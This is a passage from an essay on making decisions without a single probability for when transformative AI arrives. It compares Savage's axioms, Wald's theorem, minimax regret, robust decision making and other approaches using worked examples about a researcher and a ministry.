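Maximality alone is not enough, because it permits her to take bets on which her distributions disagree. Suppose each switch between the unit and the law costs the ministry $1 billion. The ministry could switch to the law because AI may come soon, then switch back a month later because it may not. Maximality allows each switch on its own, but together they cost $2 billion and leave the ministry where it started. To pass, the ministry has to judge a series of decisions as a whole, or refuse to reverse itself without new evidence.

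Whether a forecaster passes the evidence test depends on how she chose her set. The set with medians from 5 to 50 years passes, although it responds to evidence more slowly than a single distribution that averages its members. A set that includes every possible distribution over dates fails, because ten years without the technology arriving would leave its range of probabilities for the next ten years unchanged. A forecaster who says she can't give one number can therefore pass more easily than one who says she can't estimate anything at all.

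The action test is whether she relies on a probability she claims not to have. If she uses the worst-case rule for the ministry's decision, she is acting on 60%, and should say so. Maximality doesn't rely on a hidden number, but it often leaves several options open, and she then needs some other way to choose between them. An adviser who gives a range of 15% to 60% and then recommends against the law "until we know more" has added a preference for waiting, which doesn't follow from her range. She may have a good reason for it, such as that a law is hard to undo once companies have adapted to it. Without such a reason, she is treating the low end of her range as her real forecast.

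## Deciding what to do without a single probability

People who refuse to put a probability on a technology's arrival still have to decide what to do about it, and many Bayesians think these decisions reveal an implicit probability. Scott Alexander imagines a president who learns that a flying saucer is heading for the western United States. Although the president has no model of how aliens behave, he would probably put the military on alert but wouldn't do the same for banana plantations. In a passage that Masrani quotes, Alexander concludes that this choice "implies a probability judgment".

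Suppose a researcher can either start a five-year project, worth 10 if she finishes before transformative AI arrives and nothing if she doesn't, or do a short piece of work worth 6 for certain. She chooses the project. If *p* is her probability of finishing in time, the project has an expected value of 10*p*, which is more than 6 only when *p* is above 60%. A Bayesian would say that she must therefore think her chance is better than 60%, even if she claims to have no probabilities.

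### What one choice reveals

Her choice is as consistent with a probability of 61% as with one of 99%, so it gives only a lower bound. An observer could narrow the range by varying the certain amount, as Karnofsky does with the price of a ticket, as long as she had a consistent answer to each question.

Even the bound depends on what she values. The short piece of work might lose half its worth if AI arrives early, in which case the project is better whenever 10*p* exceeds 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or *p* is above 43%. Or she might dislike risk so much that she values a payoff in proportion to its square root, and would then need *p* above 77%. An observer who doesn't know which of these is true can't tell whether she thinks she will probably finish in time.

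### Savage's axioms

In 1954 Leonard Savage set out conditions on a person's preferences that are enough to fix a single probability for each event. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe his system as a joint treatment of expected utility and subjective probability, because it derives both from those preferences. An option, in this system, is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world. If the researcher's preferences obey Savage's axioms, an observer who knew her preference between every possible pair of options could find exactly one probability distribution that, together with a scale of value, represents her as always preferring the option with the higher expected value.

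Two of the axioms carry most of the weight:

- **Complete ordering.** Given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- **The sure-thing principle.** If two options have the same outcome in some states, her preference between them doesn't depend on what that shared outcome is.

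Suppose two research plans pay different amounts if AI arrives by 2050, but both pay 4 if it doesn't. Under the sure-thing principle, changing both 4s to 9s shouldn't affect which plan someone prefers. Siniscalchi explains in *Two out of three ain't bad* that this principle also underlies Bayesian updating. It lets us work out which plan they would prefer on learning that AI will arrive by 2050, because we can ignore what the plans would have paid otherwise.

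The researcher could reject the first axiom without contradicting herself. She might prefer the project to a sure 4, prefer a sure 8 to the project, and have no preference between the project and amounts in between. Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent between the project and a sure 6, she would prefer a sure 6.1 to the project, but she might have no preference there either. Her preferences fit any probability from 40% to 80%. She will still end up taking one option or the other, but she can take it without preferring it.

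People who make Ellsberg's choices reject the sure-thing principle, because their preference between red and blue reverses when yellow is added as a winning color to both bets. Adding yellow gives the blue bet a known chance of winning, so someone who cares about knowing the chances has a reason to let the shared outcome affect their choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, attribute these choices to people's usual suspicion that bets are rigged, a suspicion that is mistaken when nobody can rig the urn.

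The case against completeness is the stronger of the two. Al-Najjar and Weinstein can accuse people of mishandling a bet on an urn, but someone who has no opinion on whether the project is better or worse than a sure 6 hasn't mishandled anything. Savage's theorem shows that people who satisfy his axioms reveal their odds, but only to an observer who knows a great many of their preferences.

### Behaving as if one had a prior

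In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved the complete class theorem, which seems to support the Bayesian's charge without relying on Savage's axioms. He called a decision rule *admissible* if no alternative does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. He showed that, under certain mathematical conditions, every admissible rule maximises expected value for *some* prior. These conditions are met whenever there are finitely many states and options and people may choose between options at random.

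Suppose the researcher had a third option, worth 7 if AI leaves her enough time and 2 if it doesn't. Neither the project nor the sure 6 beats it in both cases. But tossing a coin to choose between those two would give her an expected 8 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the third option is inadmissible, and no prior makes it best. The project and the sure 6 are both admissible. The project is best if her prior probability of having enough time is above 60%, and the sure 6 is best if it is below that.

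The proof is geometrical. Each option is a point on a graph, with its payoff if she has time on one axis and its payoff if she doesn't on the other. These points and those she can reach by randomising form a shape, and any admissible option lies on its outer edge. A straight line can always touch the shape at that option without cutting through it, and the slope of the line gives the prior.

So the theorem guarantees that some prior would have recommended her choice, but not that she used that prior or that it will fit her next choice. Minimax regret, a rule that Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit to Savage himself, shows how large this gap can be. *Lecture 04* (2025) defines an option's regret in a given state as the value of the best option in that state minus the value of the chosen option. The rule picks the option whose largest regret across states is smallest.

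In the table below, the researcher first chooses between the project and the sure 6. Then someone offers her an expanded project, which would gain her 15 if she finished in time but lose her 10 if she didn't.

| | In time | Too late | Largest regret at first | Largest regret after the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Sure 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Expanded project | 15 | −10 | | 16 |

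At first she takes the sure 6, as someone would who put the probability of finishing in time below 60%. After the offer she takes the ordinary project, as someone would who put it between 60% and 67%. She has learned nothing about AI, and she doesn't want the expanded project. No single prior fits both choices, although each fits some prior, so neither choice reveals a credence that she had all along.

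Many people would count this against minimax regret, because an option that she rejects has changed how she ranks the other two. That is a fair objection to the rule, but it doesn't support the Bayesian's claim to know what she believes.

### Planning across many futures

Planners who have to build reservoirs or sea walls for an uncertain climate often use robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends this method when the future is too hard to predict for a best estimate to be useful. The planners use a computer to test candidate plans against a large number of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which each plan fails, try to repair it, and prefer a plan that does tolerably across many futures to one that is ideal for a single forecast. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025)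 argues that searching for better predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous.

Three futures are enough to show how this would work for the researcher. Her long project fails in every future where AI arrives within five years, so she might instead work in stages and publish results as she goes. If she had plenty of time, the staged version would be worth somewhat less than the long project.

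| | AI arrives in year 2 | In year 4 | In year 10 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long project | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Sure 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Staged project | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The staged project is within 3 of the best option in each of these futures, though it is never the best itself. It is also the minimax regret choice.

But she chose which futures to include. If she adds one where AI arrives next month, before she has published anything, the staged project is worth 0 there and its largest regret rises to 6. Minimax regret then favours the sure 6 again. To leave that future out, she has to judge that it is too unlikely to matter. *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* is a post about methods of this kind, and its author accepted in a discussion that the charge of arbitrariness was justified. The reply mentioned "judgment calls" and advised against focusing on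 "hyper-unrealistic worst cases", which also requires judging how likely those cases are.

The method can still work despite this, because ruling out next month takes much less knowledge than giving 35% to arrival by 2040. She also has to consider likelihood at the end, when she chooses between the staged project and the long one. If early arrival means year 4, the staged project has the highest expected value when the probability of early arrival is between 29% and 67%. Two colleagues who put it at 35% and 60% can therefore agree on the plan without agreeing on the probability. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, recommends using benefit-cost analysis in a similar way, starting from a wide range of views, finding out which of them change the ranking of the options, and looking for actions that do well across the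 range.

### Proposing options and criticising them

Masrani thinks the president could deal with the saucer without any probabilities. He and his advisers would think of possible actions and an argument for each, criticise them as hard as they could, and repeat this for longer if the decision was more important. They would then take the action that best survived the criticism. They would immediately reject alerting the banana plantations because it wouldn't accomplish anything. Masrani accepts expected value as one criticism among others, valid when the actions and payoffs are clear and the situation repeats many times, as it does for a computer that plays Go.

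This procedure has the great advantage of producing new options. When a friend asked whether he should quit his job, Masrani asked whether he could go part-time, take a leave of absence or change something about the work, rather than comparing quitting with staying. The researcher might well think of the staged project in a conversation like this, whereas Savage's axioms only help her rank options she already has.

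The procedure is less helpful when a criticism applies to every option. "AI might arrive before you finish" applies to the five-year project, but also to a task that takes a week. The researcher should take it seriously for the project and ignore it for the task, because AI is so unlikely to arrive within a week. Similarly, alerting the banana plantations is pointless only if the aliens are unlikely to want bananas. The president therefore has to judge what is likely, as Alexander rightly says, though Masrani is right that the judgement needn't be a number.

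When options tie, Masrani says to keep criticising them until only one is left. If the researcher has to answer by Friday and has not ruled out either the staged project or the sure 6, she will need some other way to choose.

### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to act without relying on a forecast. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* recommends policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, develops the idea. It makes resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks and treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

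Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), sorts the resilience measures into four kinds. The first protects democratic institutions and civil society, the second builds the technical and policy skills that any defence would need, the third helps however AI develops, and the fourth assumes that AI stays under human control. Governments would also pay for research on risks and for systems to monitor them.

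Much of this would be sensible on almost any forecast. But the test of whether a policy helps even if the risk is negligible covers only one end of the range. In the earlier example, the ministry's law cost $40 billion and saved $100 billion only if transformative AI arrived by 2040, so it fails the test even if the ministry considers arrival 90% likely. On a strict reading, the monitoring unit also fails unless it has other benefits worth its $1 billion cost, because it saves nothing if transformative AI doesn't arrive.

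A reader of the first essay asked whether policies should also have to help if the risk is high. If the ministry applied both tests, it would reject both the law and inaction, because each fails a different test. It could then look for policies that pass both, but if there aren't enough of those, it would have to decide which failure matters more. That depends partly on how likely each case is.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. This political principle doesn't involve likelihood, and someone can accept it without a view about AI. But their warning that drastic interventions would make things much worse applies only if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Here they do rely on a judgement of likelihood. They say they are describing what they see as the median outcome, though they haven't tried to quantify probabilities.

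### Planning with a wide distribution

Ord uses his distribution directly. In his essay for Forethought, he considers writing a book, which would take about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. By the same calculation, the researcher's long project is worth 8, and she should choose it over the sure 6. She would make the same choice with any probability of early arrival below 40%, so her decision doesn't depend on the probability being exactly 20%.

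He warns policymakers against two misuses of a wide distribution. One is to pick whichever credible date they like best, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until it is too late to do much.

Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge by preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be betting on early arrival rather than hedging. They would then neglect work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, finishing a PhD or rising through a government department. They might also base their plans too closely on present conditions, when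 by 2035 the leading AI companies could be different and China might have caught up in making chips.

But work done now may be worth more because so few people are doing it. If that raised the value of the researcher's short project by a third, from 6 to 8, the short project would be worth as much as the long one. Ord accepts that this effect is sometimes larger than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

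One commenter on the essay agreed that people should have wide distributions but thought most of them should still focus on short timelines. The commenter gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within five years. If the researcher runs out of time at that point, her long project is worth only 5. The commenter also argued that work aimed at early arrival has more leverage, because early arrival is more dangerous and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. The commenter added that such work tends to remain useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI arrives early.

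The disagreement is therefore only partly about dates. Even at Ord's 20%, the short piece of work would be better if leverage raised its value by more than a third. More accurate forecasts of when AI will arrive wouldn't show how large the leverage is.

### Refusing free information

The worst-case rule can make people turn down free information, as it did when the forecaster would have paid not to look at the engineer's coin. Al-Najjar and Weinstein raise the same objection to Ellsberg's choices using a version of his urn, and the objection works equally well with the earlier example of 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones. A woman who follows the worst-case rule must choose between two bets that each pay $10, one on "red or yellow" and the other on "blue or yellow". The second has a known 2/3 chance of winning, so it is worth $6.67 to her. The first could have a chance as low as 1/3,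 so its worst-case value is $3.33, and she prefers the second.

Now someone offers to tell her, before she chooses, whether the marble is yellow. If it is, she wins either way. If it isn't, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of blue is between 0 and 2/3, so she will bet on red under the worst-case rule. Accepting the information would therefore leave her with "red or yellow", the bet she likes less, and she would pay up to $3.33 not to be told. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think anyone who behaves like this should be as embarrassed as a statistician who preferred not to look at all the data.

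She could avoid the problem by sticking to her original plan and betting on blue, but then her choice can depend on the size of an earlier fee. Suppose she starts with a choice between red and blue alone, and can pay a fee beforehand to also win if the marble is yellow. If the fee is $3, she pays it, and her best plan is to bet on blue if the marble isn't yellow. If it is $4, she doesn't pay, and her best plan is to bet on red. In both cases she may then learn that the marble isn't yellow and face the same choice between red and blue with the same information. But she bets on blue in the first case and red in the second, even though she can't recover the $3 and never paid the $4.

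Siniscalchi replies that the bettor isn't averse to information. Declining it ensures that she will bet according to her present preferences, so she is giving up information in exchange for commitment. If she could bind herself in advance to bet on blue, learning about yellow wouldn't hurt her. In general, information can't hurt people who can bind themselves, since they can always plan to ignore it.

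Al-Najjar and Weinstein considered the comparison with a smoker who throws away his cigarettes and rejected it. They argue that the smoker can't reason his craving away, but the woman invented her way of dealing with uncertainty and can change it. Siniscalchi answers that if she has thought it over and kept her preferences, critics who call those preferences irrational are only expressing their own taste for consistency.

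In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) favour decision theories that merely permit people to avoid free evidence over theories that oblige them to. That counts against the worst-case rule, which obliges the woman to refuse.

Siniscalchi explains her behaviour well, but a ministry that paid not to read a report on AI progress would have trouble justifying that to the public. It can usually avoid this by announcing in advance what it will do after each possible finding, as long as its successors stick to the plan. The objection also doesn't apply to everyone who rejects a single probability. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly leave aside minimax regret and the economist Truman Bewley's theory of incomplete preferences, so they haven't shown that someone who declines to rank the project against a sure 6 must ever refuse to learn more.
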